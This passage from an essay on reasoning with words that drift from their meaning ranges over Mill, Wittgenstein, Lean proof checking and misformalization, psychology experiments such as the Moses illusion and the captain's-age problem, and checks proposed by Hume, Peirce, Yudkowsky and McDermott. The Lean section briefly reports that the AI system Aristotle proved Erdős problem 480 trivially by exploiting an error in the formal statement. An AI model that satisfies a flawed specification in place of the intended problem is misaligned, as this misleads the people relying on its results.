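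Ordinary language also doesn't reliably meet the other half of the condition, that signs keep one interpretation. Mill writes in the preceding chapter that a technical term gets its meaning from its inventor, whereas a common word gets its meaning from the circumstances in which people habitually use it. As those circumstances change, the meaning changes too, without anyone deciding to change it.

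He compares words to coins whose inscriptions wear off as they pass from hand to hand. People can restore a word's meaning only by continually going back to the things it stands for. Someone who knows the laws of a subject only as formulas will apply them where other causes interfere, and may eventually fail to recognise which cases a formula covers.

Mill thought that number was almost the only subject in which the reasoning alone shows whether a conclusion will hold in practice. But in 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published a notation with exact rules for "all", "not" and "if", which a person can follow as mechanically as the rules of algebra, whatever the subject. From a false premise, someone following those rules could still conclude that Ann's balloon will fall to the ground, as a stone would. So the steps can be followed without attending to meaning in subjects other than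 number, but somebody still has to compare the premises with the facts.

His practical advice is also doubtful. He wanted words whose parts show their meaning, and praised German for forming compounds from native roots. But the German word for oxygen, *Sauerstoff*, means "acid-stuff" and comes from an eighteenth-century theory that all acids contain oxygen, which hydrochloric acid does not. German chemists still reason well about oxygen because they ignore what the parts of the word mean.

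### Five o'clock on the sun

Berkeley and Mill disagree about how often a person must check what words stand for, but both expect the person to find an idea or a phenomenon to contemplate. Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the assumption that a word's meaning is something that accompanies it in the mind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines sending someone shopping with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a chart of colour samples, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. Wittgenstein says that no meaning of "five" was in question here, only how the shopkeeper used the word. He later writes that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

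Wittgenstein argues that a mental picture can't settle how a word is correctly applied. Suppose the word "cube" brings a drawing of a cube to someone's mind. The person may still apply the word to a triangular prism, and it is easy to invent a method of projection by which the drawing fits the prism. The drawing may suggest one application more strongly than the others, but someone still has to use it in one way or another.

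If this is right, a juror who deliberates about intent without calling its meaning to mind isn't missing anything. Reasoning fails when the words have no established use in the case at hand. Wittgenstein wrote that philosophical problems arise when language "goes on holiday", and elsewhere compared the confused philosopher's language to an engine idling. One of his examples is the sentence "It is five o'clock on the sun." A speaker may feel sure of understanding it because everyone knows what five o'clock means on earth. But people set the hours by the sun's position in the sky over a place on earth, and that practice gives them no way to tell the time on the sun itself.

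On this view, a word drifts when people keep using it after it no longer affects what people do in the practice it came from. Suppose analysts planning a merger use "synergy" for the yearly saving from running one payroll department instead of two. The word then has consequences, since a smaller synergy means a lower price for the company. If a manager keeps saying "synergy" when no figure, comparison or decision depends on the word, it has drifted. A colleague can test for this by asking what anyone would do differently if the manager left it out.

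The difficulty with this test is that the manager's word may be very useful, for example in winning the board's approval, just as the disputant's terms were useful in winning debates. If every kind of use counts, hardly any word fails the test. Wittgenstein's defender can answer that persuading a board and forecasting savings are different practices, and that the manager is doing the first while appearing to do the second. That seems right, but it brings back the older question of whether the word corresponds to any facts about mergers. Treating meaning as use changes where people should look for a word's content, but the word still needs to have some.

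In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein held that mathematical signs must also have a use "in *mufti*" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics. On this view, that use makes algebra more than a game with marks. We can ignore what the *x* in the opening equation stands for during three lines of algebra because people also use such signs when they buy tickets and count the change.

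### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Computer-checked proof is the extreme case of reasoning without attention to meaning. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as a kind of program. A small component called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed list of rules. A person must understand the rules to know that they preserve truth, but the kernel only has to apply them.

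The method can handle very long arguments. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports a complete Lean proof of this theorem about three-dimensional shapes, based mainly on a book of more than 500 pages. People can also have a checked proof before they understand it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a draft proof by ChatGPT that wrongly assumed a certain function never gives two inputs the same output. The mathematicians discovered the gap only after another program, Aristotle, had produced a complete Lean proof. They had to translate that proof into ordinary language to find out that Aristotle had replaced the faulty function with one that worked.

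Even in a formal proof, a symbol must keep a single interpretation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled program disagreed. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the definition gave an empty text, while the program returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Because anything follows from a contradiction, Fermat's Last Theorem could then be "proved" in a few lines. The proof relied on an extra assumption that compiled code can be trusted, which Lean lists on request. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and its developers have since fixed the function.

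Strict checkers reject such assumptions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe one called Comparator, which allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. It also requires the proved statement to be identical to a copy that people have already approved. A person must judge whether that copy expresses the intended problem. For their project, Bloom reviewed by hand the statements that software had translated into Lean.

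A proof also covers only the statement the kernel checked. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but differ from the standard one in their smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove a well-known conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026), but the check of the first statement doesn't show that Lean has checked this stronger one.

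Mathematicians call a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one a misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements, 291 of which contributors have corrected. One concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5. The Lean definition required every coefficient to be odd, but Lean also gives this polynomial a coefficient of 0 for *x*³, *x*⁴ and every higher power, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so anyone could have proved any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients". The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs in the polynomial.

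Of the 291 errors, 252 arose in translating a clear text into Lean, and the other 39 came from gaps or mistakes in the text itself. Most such errors may have little effect on how people use the statements. An audit of 100 statements in the same library found 14 that were unfaithful, but only three made the intended claim weaker.

Sometimes an informal problem has more than one meaning. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős uses the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, that share never approaches a fixed value as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density from a lower one. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the statement on the reading that requires an exact density and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version is still open.

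In another case, Lean verified a proof of a mistranslated statement. The mathematician John Baez reports that the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof for Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal version. The proof was valid, but it did not solve the intended problem.

Problem 124 is harder to classify. One case starts with a list of all the powers of 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of entries from the list, using each entry at most once. Erdős asked this for any set of bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

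One version of the problem counts 1 as a power of each of the bases 3, 4 and 7, so the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, so the sums cannot skip a number. This is because, for each base *d*, the powers below any entry *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which comes to at least *x* − 1 across the three bases. The other version leaves out the 1s, so the sums miss numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 6, and this short argument no longer works.

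In November 2025, Aristotle proved the easier version in Lean. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on a Lean users' forum, that the formal proof answered a question Erdős had asked in print in 1997. But the original paper, which Erdős wrote with three colleagues in 1996, contains the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question the following year, though he mentioned some weak evidence against this. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, so Erdős and his colleagues may never have noticed it. Lean's kernel would accept the proof whichever question Erdős meant to ask.

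## What do experiments show about people who reason in words?

Hume and Campbell both expected a fluent speaker to notice at once when a familiar word is out of place, but neither tested this. Psychologists began testing it around 1980, and their participants often missed a wrong word even when they knew the facts that made it wrong.

### Moses and the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that in the Bible Noah took the animals. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981, and Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates their results with those of twelve later studies. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, participants saw four such questions on a computer screen for five seconds each and missed the wrong name 52% of the time. A separate check tested whether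 they knew the right name. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to judge true or false, the rate fell to 27%. But these participants read from a booklet instead of a timed screen, so the change to statements may not be the only reason the rate was lower.

People might say "two" because they have forgotten the story, because they skip over the name, or because they politely answer the question they assume the experimenter meant. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested all three explanations in 1991. They told some participants to report faulty questions instead of answering them, so that politeness gave them no reason to answer, and these participants still missed about a third of the errors. Studying the correct facts just beforehand made little difference (31% missed, against 35% without studying). In another experiment, participants read each question one word at a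 time, at their own pace. Even when they missed the error, they spent longer on the wrong name than on the other content words, so they had not skipped the name.

People miss the error only if the wrong name resembles the right one. Nobody falls for the question when it names Nixon instead of Moses. *The Moses illusion* favours a two-stage explanation. A reader first compares the question roughly with what they remember, and looks closely at a word only if that comparison shows a mismatch. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received orders from God involving water, so the reader doesn't look closely at "Moses". Campbell had already proposed nearly the same thing, that a speaker checks a sentence only if a word in it feels odd.

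Readers miss fewer errors when something draws their attention to the wrong word. In a French-language study by Brédart and Modolo, they missed 9% of the errors when the sentence began "It was Moses who …", but 34% when that opening emphasized a different word. Dutch participants whose instructions stressed accuracy missed 18%, while those told to balance accuracy with speed missed 33%. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a Glasgow thesis, reports that readers who notice such errors do so slightly late, and that their eye movements are then severely disrupted. It reports only weak signs that readers unconsciously register the errors they fail to report.

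In the Moses illusion, the word "Moses" has a clear meaning that stays the same throughout the question, but people fail to check it against the facts. Researchers have found the effect in three languages and in many laboratories, so it is one of the best-established results in this field. The exact rates are less certain because they vary with the questions and instructions, and Büttner's table of rates omits the number of participants.

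### Where should the survivors be buried?

In the Moses question, a reader needs to remember a story to spot the error. Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford removed that need in 1993. They described an air crash and asked where the survivors should be buried. Anyone who knows what "survivor" means knows that survivors are alive, yet 40% of the participants missed the problem. Büttner gives the rates for several versions of the question:

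| Whom the question proposed to bury | Share who noticed the problem |
|---|---|
| The surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
| The survivors | 60% |
| The surviving dead | 23% |
| The injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |

Few people noticed the problem with burying the injured, which is not surprising because "injured" only implies that a person is alive. It is stranger that three-quarters of the readers accepted "the surviving dead", in which two neighbouring words contradict each other. This contradiction is easier to see than those in the phrases Leibniz worried about, such as "the fastest motion", which emerge only after some analysis. Büttner's explanation is that readers expect a question about burial to involve dead people, and "dead" fits so well that they pay little attention to the word before it.

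Barton and Sanford then varied the accident. When the question was about a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% of participants noticed that survivors do not need burying, depending on the wording. With an air crash, only 26% to 46% did. Both versions used the word "survivors", but people expect an air crash, and not a bicycle crash, to be fatal. In a further experiment, adding details relevant to choosing a burial place lowered the share of participants who noticed from 76% to 49%.

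This complicates Campbell's claim that familiar subjects protect people from nonsense. Readers have heard so much about air crashes and funerals that they assume the expected meaning before working out the actual one, which makes the wrong word harder to notice. Campbell could answer, correctly, that people rarely hear anyone discuss burying survivors, but then readers should find the phrase odd, and many do not.

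### How old is the captain?

Around 1980, a team at the IREM in Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, gave 97 pupils aged about seven to nine this problem: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, so how old is the captain? The team had assumed that children consider whether the numbers in a problem are relevant to the question, and one member wanted to make sure. According to the team's report, *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), 76 of the 97 pupils used the numbers to give the captain's age.

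The team then wrote six similar problems and gave them to pupils in thirteen classes, adding the question "What do you think of this problem?" Of 171 younger pupils, 127 gave an age without expressing doubt, 16 gave one but said something was odd, and only 20 said nobody could answer. Among 118 pupils about two years older, 23 gave an age without doubt, 13 gave one with doubt, and 74 said it was impossible. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* reports that three-quarters of the younger pupils and a third of the older ones gave an age, but only the second figure includes those who expressed doubt. With doubters included in both groups, 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones computed an age from the numbers.

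The basic result has been replicated. In *Le problème de l'âge du capitaine*, Vlassis and Demonty (2015) report that 79% of 96 pupils in their second and third years of school answered "36" to the same problem with the sheep and goats exchanged. The effect of age is less clear. The older pupils in Grenoble did much better, but according to the Colorado Department of Education, some studies have found that the compulsion to calculate gets worse with age.

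These children's remarks suggest that the words did mean something to them. One pupil had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. She explained that adding gives 130, which is rather big, and subtracting gives 120, which is big too, but dividing gives 25, "and that's all right". She knew what an age is and rejected two answers because no shepherd is that old, but she did not ask why the number of sheep per dog should be the shepherd's age. A younger child, told that he had 10 red pencils in his left pocket, gave his own age as 20. When an adult pointed out that he knew he was not 20, he replied that it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

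Pupils can also fail to notice that a problem is unanswerable when its numbers give a plausible answer. In one class of 28, nine pupils said they could not work out the captain's age from 36 sheep of which 10 fall into the water, but then worked out their teacher's age from 7 rows of 4 tables. The teacher was 28. A boy called Peter found the second problem "less silly" than the first.

Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018), in *I added the numbers, it's math!*, tested whether the classroom setting leads pupils to calculate answers to nonsensical problems. They gave 48 pupils at a bilingual school in Berlin five nonsensical problems mixed with five ordinary ones, half the pupils in a mathematics class and half in a language class. On average, pupils in the mathematics class calculated an answer to 2.87 of the nonsensical problems, and those in the language class to 2.33. With 24 pupils in each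 group, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the study does not establish whether the setting matters.

The interviews afterwards are more useful than the averages. One pupil said she wrote down a number because it was a mathematics test and she had to answer every question, as the researcher had told the class. Another had simply added the numbers, and noticed what was wrong only when the researcher read the problem aloud. A third reported always checking the work, but meant checking that the numbers were correct. These pupils gave similar answers for different reasons. The second had not compared the words with the situation, which is the same failure as in the Moses illusion. The first may have understood the situation and written what she thought the test demanded, so her answer is not evidence that she had lost track of what the words represented. The same doubt applies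 to pupils who wrote "31 remainder 12" for the bus problem.

### The feeling of knowing how a zipper works

As Leibniz saw, people can be wrong in thinking that they could explain something if asked. In work published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a way to measure this mistake. They trained people to use a scale from 1 for shallow understanding to 7 for deep, with examples of each level, then asked them to rate how well they understood everyday devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

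The first study had only 16 participants, all Yale graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve in all. People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Ratings fell more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films, so general modesty after a test does not fully explain the drop. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth, and other researchers have since found it in children and experts.

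The natural interpretation is that people trying to explain a zipper reach a step they cannot fill in and realise they know less about zippers than they thought. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking people to explain one item and then rate all six on their list again. Two of the experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, had a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead. The table shows the average ratings before and after the task in these two experiments.

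| Between the two ratings, participants … | Devices only | Devices, nature and economics |
|---|---|---|
| explained the item they were rating | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| explained a different item | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
| copied out a text | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

Trying to explain how snow forms lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zippers about as much as trying to explain zippers did. Even copying a text lowered them somewhat, perhaps because people tend to give lower ratings the second time they are asked. Ratings fell about twice as much when people tried to explain something as when they didn't, though more people seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to explain, which makes the comparison less clean. A lower rating therefore shows that someone has become less confident, but not that they have found a particular gap in what they know about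 zippers.

The question may also mislead people. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "What do I do to operate it?" or "How do its parts produce the result?" Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound. A participant could therefore rate their understanding in the first sense, write an explanation, and then rate it in the second. Their rating could fall because of this equivocation, even if they had never overestimated their understanding. To prevent this, Meyers and colleagues spelled out the second sense before both ratings, and the ratings still fell.

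Looking at what people produce is a better test of whether they lack the knowledge. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at Liverpool, asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle. All of them could recognise a bicycle and most could ride one, but many drew the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

In these experiments, the claim that lacks content is "I understand how it works". The evidence does not show that the word "bicycle" or "zipper" is itself empty for the people who use it. The manager who said that the merger would succeed because of synergy made the same kind of empty claim, and would probably have given a high rating if asked how well they understood it. The research supports Leibniz's main point that feeling you understand something is poor evidence that you can explain it. The popular advice to correct a false feeling of understanding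 by trying to explain the thing in question has weaker support than its reputation suggests.

### Describing a robber's face

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that words can also interfere with something a person knows well, an effect they called verbal overshadowing. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up.

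Other researchers had mixed success reproducing the effect. *Why do words hurt*, a review of this work, lists five papers that reproduced it with faces and two that did not. The review also cites a 2001 meta-analysis that found a small effect. Schooler himself later called the effect "sometimes difficult to replicate".

In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment using a common plan they had fixed in advance. Zwaan, whose laboratory was one of 31 in the first round, explains in *Verbal overshadowing* (2014) that the plan put two of the tasks in the wrong order. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on something else before the line-up. In the original experiment, participants had waited first and then described him. The laboratories therefore ran a second round in the right order.

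Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that describing the robber straight away lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while describing him after 20 minutes lowered them by 16. The effect is real but smaller than the original 25 points, and the mistaken timing nearly eliminated it.

In the second round, unlike in the first, people described a face they had partly forgotten, and they saw the line-up soon afterwards. Either difference could be the cause. A vague description might mislead the person who gave it, or describing the face might leave people attending to separate features for a few minutes, when they would do better to take in the face as a whole. Laura Mickes and John Wixted raised a further problem in 2015. The robber was in every line-up, so describing him might only have made people more reluctant to choose anyone.

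Brent Wilson, Travis Seale-Carlisle and Mickes addressed both points in 2018 by adding line-ups without the culprit. Describing the face after a delay made people worse at telling the culprit from innocent people, but describing it immediately did not. Later descriptions also contained more features that would fit many faces and fewer that would single out one. That favours the first explanation, though it does not rule out the second.

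A description such as "short dark hair, average build" has a clear meaning and may be entirely true of the robber. But it is also true of many other men, and the witness seems to rely on it in place of a better memory. This comes closest to the failure of the plank-cutter, who reasoned from the wording of a problem and lost track of the wood. The comparison is weak, though, because recognising a face is not reasoning, and nobody in these experiments drew a conclusion from premises.

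### Talking through a puzzle

Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks extended the idea to reasoning in 1993. They studied insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly after being stuck. In one such problem, ten coins form a triangle that points up, and the solver has to make it point down by moving only three coins. The solution is to move the coins at the corners. People who had to put their thinking into words, either while working or during a pause, solved fewer insight problems than people who did not. Verbalizing did not have this effect on problems that people solve step by step. Schooler and his colleagues concluded that insight depends on processes that people cannot report, and that language disrupts those processes.

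Later experiments give little support to this conclusion. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud on a well-known puzzle about fixing a candle to a wall. In 2010, Ken Gilhooly and colleagues gave insight problems and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial of each kind, to 40 people who worked in silence and 40 who talked as they worked. Talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones. In 2015, Linden Ball and colleagues found that people who thought aloud were behind at the halfway point but had caught up by the end. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) found that saying one's thoughts aloud has almost no effect on how well people do a task, but that having to explain them does change performance.

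The 1993 result is therefore too weak to show that words block insight. Gilhooly's result is more plausible, since someone moving coins around in their head may well find it hard to describe them at the same time. But a person who solves a puzzle more slowly because they are talking has not been misled by their words, so we could learn little about any of the four failures even from a firm result.

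### Reasoning after the loss of language

If people reason partly without words, their words can drift from their own thoughts as well as from the outside world. In the 1940s the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked other mathematicians how they worked, and nearly all said that they used neither words nor equations while struggling with a hard problem. Karlsson's *When is it better to think without words?* describes how Hadamard himself, when working on an infinite series, pictured something like a ribbon, thicker where the important terms might be. He still had to write the result out to find out whether it was right. The physicist Richard Feynman insisted that his notes were the work itself, not a record of it. These reports by people about their own minds are hard to check.

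Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke, can hardly understand or produce a sentence but can still do arithmetic, play chess, work out causes and effects, and judge what another person believes. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews such cases. Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three such men in 2005. The men could not reliably use word order to tell "The lion chased the boy" from "The boy chased the lion", but they could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59.

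Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. In healthy people, a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when they read or listen to sentences. Fedorenko and her co-authors report that these areas respond weakly or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles or computer code. In 2025 Hope Kean and colleagues found that the language areas showed little or no response while healthy adults worked on logic problems, and that people with severe aphasia did well on similar problems. Fedorenko and her co-authors also note that some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently but reason poorly.

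Critics of this view can point to other patients. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language did worse at working out the rule in a card-sorting task. Healthy people also did worse when they had to keep repeating a word aloud. But a stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas at the same time, and repeating a word takes effort, so neither finding is decisive. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013) found a more specific difficulty. People with aphasia could pick out farm animals from a set of pictures nearly as well as other people, but had more trouble picking out green things. Farm animals have many features in common, whereas green things may share only their colour. Lupyan and Mirman take this as a sign that a word helps people focus on one property and ignore the rest.

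Evidence from stroke patients is also limited because they spoke for decades before they lost their language, and may have needed words to learn arithmetic. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a spoken or signed language, and so without number words, have trouble exactly matching sets of more than three objects. So there is good evidence that people can reason without language, but much weaker evidence that they could have learned to do so without it.

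These experiments make it more likely that a person can have an understanding of buses or planks that does not consist of sentences, and so can fail to consult it. They also make it more likely that what people say about their reasoning may be produced separately from the reasoning, as with the pupil who copied "32" and filled in the working. However, none of the experiments shows a person reasoning with words that have lost their content.

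A Swedish group led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested that last possibility in 2005, though with choices instead of arguments. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising earrings or a smile that only the rejected face had. Those reasons were clear and accurately described the photograph they were holding, but could not have led to their original choice.

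## Do images, examples and rewording catch the error?

Readers can overlook a word they know to be wrong, and people feel they understand things they cannot explain. Philosophers, scientists and essayists have therefore proposed deliberate checks, six of which cover most of the advice. A reasoner can picture what the words describe, trace a word back to an experience, try the claim on a case, ask what difference it would make if the claim were true, say it in other words, or replace a suggestive word with an arbitrary label.

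This argument gives all six something to find:

> Freedom requires security.
> Security requires control.
> So freedom requires control.

The argument's form is valid, and many people would accept both premises. Suppose Ana wants to criticise the government at a meeting in the town square. If a gang will beat her for it, she isn't free to speak, so freedom requires security, meaning Ana's own safety. The second premise, that security requires control, is most convincing when it is about a government, which cannot protect itself from plots unless it can search and arrest the plotters. But someone who uses the conclusion to defend censorship takes "control" to mean the power to decide what people may say. The meaning of "security" has changed from a speaker's safety to a government's, and the meaning of "control" has changed from arresting plotters to approving speeches.

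If each word keeps the same meaning throughout, the argument is quite good. To speak freely, Ana needs to be safe from the gang, and that safety requires police who can stop the gang, so her freedom to speak requires such police. But this conclusion doesn't support censorship.

### Pictures, experiences and cases

Orwell (1946), in *Politics and the English Language*, observed that people thinking about something abstract tend to start with words, and that phrases in current use then blur or even change the intended meaning. He advised putting off words as long as possible and getting the meaning clear through pictures and sensations. The writer should then choose phrases that fit the meaning, and only afterwards consider how they will strike someone else.

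A reader can also picture what a word refers to. Orwell complained that political writers used "pacification" for bombing defenceless villages, driving the inhabitants into the countryside and burning their huts. He thought writers need such words when they want to name things without calling up pictures of them.

To check the argument about freedom, a reasoner might picture Ana speaking unharmed in the square, and then, for the second premise, police searching a flat for a plotter's weapons. Comparing the two pictures shows that the first is about Ana's safety and the second is about the government's. But the reasoner could instead keep picturing the square and add a line of police between Ana and the gang. That picture fits both premises and the conclusion, so the reasoner would notice neither shift. Picturing catches the error here only if the reasoner starts a new picture for each sentence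 and shows in it what the sentence's author would need for it to be true.

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), proposed a check for words that may have no meaning. He divided the mind's contents into impressions, which are vivid experiences such as seeing, feeling pain or being angry, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions in memory and imagination. Because ideas are faint, people confuse them with one another, and someone who has often used a word comes to believe that it stands for a definite idea. Hume wrote that when a word seems suspect, we should ask "from what impression is that supposed idea derived?" If nobody can name one, that strengthens the suspicion that the word has no meaning.

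Hume looked for the impression behind the word "power", as in the power of one billiard ball to move another. We see one ball strike and the other move, but we never see a power pass between them. He eventually found an impression inside the observer, who has seen many such collisions and feels the mind pass from the first motion to an expectation of the second. This check changed Hume's view of what "power" stood for, but it did not show that the word was empty.

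Ana can answer the question for both words. She traces "security" to the relief of walking home unafraid and "control" to the experience of holding somebody back. A reasoner who repeats the question every time a word occurs may notice that "control" in the conclusion comes from a different experience, having to wait for permission. A change in "security" is harder to notice, because a minister whose enemies are in prison may feel much the same relief as Ana. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume explains that ambiguity enters reasoning about such subjects gradually, as people mistake similar things for the same thing, whereas in geometry they can always replace a word with its definition or look at the figure.

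Hume also gave an exception to his own rule. He thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could notice the gap in a series of samples and imagine the missing shade, and so have an idea without the matching impression. Hume called the case too unusual to matter, but it means that failing to find an impression doesn't prove that a word is meaningless.

Feynman used to test claims on examples. In his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls that mathematicians would tell him a theorem one condition at a time while he imagined an object that fit. A set was a ball, two disjoint sets were two balls, and with further conditions the balls changed colour or grew hair. When the mathematicians stated the conclusion, he checked whether it was true of the object he had imagined.

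The same memoir describes physics students Feynman taught in Brazil around 1950. They knew that light is polarized when it reflects from "a medium with an index", and could even give the angle. But when Feynman told them to look at the bay outside through a strip of polarizing film and turn it, they were amazed to see the light change. They had not realised that water was a medium with an index. He also objected to a textbook that defined triboluminescence as the light crystals emit when crushed. He said a student could not go home and try that, but could try crushing a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark.

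For the argument about freedom, the obvious example is the square where police hold off the gang. Ana is free and safe, and there is control, so the argument seems to hold. The reasoner will notice the shifts in meaning only by looking for cases that separate the senses. In one such case, the police hold off the gang but nobody reads the speeches beforehand, so Ana is free without the control that the censor wants. In another, the government is in no danger but its own police beat anyone who speaks, so the government is secure while Ana is not.

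### Effects, other words and bare labels

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce criticised the grades of clearness that logicians had taken from Leibniz. He argued that recognising a thing easily may be only a feeling of mastery, and that nobody learns anything new by analysing definitions. He added a further grade, which a person reaches by considering what effects the thing would have that could conceivably matter in practice. Peirce held that the idea of these effects is the whole idea of the thing. Calling a stone hard, for example, means that many other substances will not scratch it.

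To use the maxim as a check, the reasoner writes down what people would observe if a sentence were true and what they would observe if it were false. If Ana's kind of security increases, fewer speakers go home injured, whereas if the government's does, fewer plots succeed, and one can change without the other. The two kinds of control also differ in what people would observe, since with one the courts try more plotters and with the other the censors return more speeches with lines crossed out. Asking what people would observe exposes both shifts, provided the reasoner asks again each time the word appears.

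Applied strictly, though, Peirce's maxim can rule out too much. He concluded that Catholics and Protestants only imagine they disagree about whether communion wine becomes blood, as long as they agree about all its perceptible effects. A Catholic would answer that the doctrine was never about perceptible effects. Peirce also considered a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anyone tries to scratch it, and wrote in 1878 that calling it soft would not be false. By 1905 he had changed his mind, holding that what matters is what would have happened if someone had tried. Under the corrected maxim, a word's meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the test.

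Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, based his check on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or a few related words. Two people might argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there. When they restate their claims without the word "sound", one says the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says nobody has an experience of hearing, and they no longer disagree. A shared word can also hide a real disagreement. If two people both call Socrates human, but only one expects him to die after drinking hemlock, they will discover the disagreement only by saying what they expect.

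His rules are stricter than the game's. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), he writes that players must also give up synonyms that are not on the card, and must not invent a new short label for the same thing. Instead, they should visualise the details and describe them. For example, they might describe a bat as a tapering wooden rod that someone can grip and swing.

Under these rules the argument about freedom becomes:

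> Ana cannot speak in the square if a gang will beat her for it.
> Ministers cannot stop plots against them unless the police can search homes and arrest people.
> So Ana cannot speak in the square unless an official has approved her speech.

These three sentences are no longer connected. Rewording is the most effective of the six checks on this example, but it depends on following Yudkowsky's rule against synonyms. "Liberty requires safety; safety requires authority; so liberty requires authority" uses all new words but keeps the same two shifts in meaning.

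A rewording can also leave out something that matters. Yudkowsky describes a university degree as a piece of paper with writing on it, to show students that they may have lost sight of learning. This description is concrete and true, but it omits that many employers reject applicants without a degree, which may give a student good reason to want one.

The last check comes from computer science. AI researchers of the 1970s often gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the American researcher Drew McDermott objected that researchers who used these names were assuming what they had yet to show. As quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he recommended calling a program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether its author could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He also accepted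 names that describe what the code does, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER".

McDermott did not object to naming ordinary code after its purpose, because programmers already know how to do the tasks it performs. The problem arises when nobody knows how to do the task and the name makes it look done. He found the same fault in Conniver, a programming language he had helped create, which called multiple databases "contexts" and so made understanding a sentence in context seem easy.

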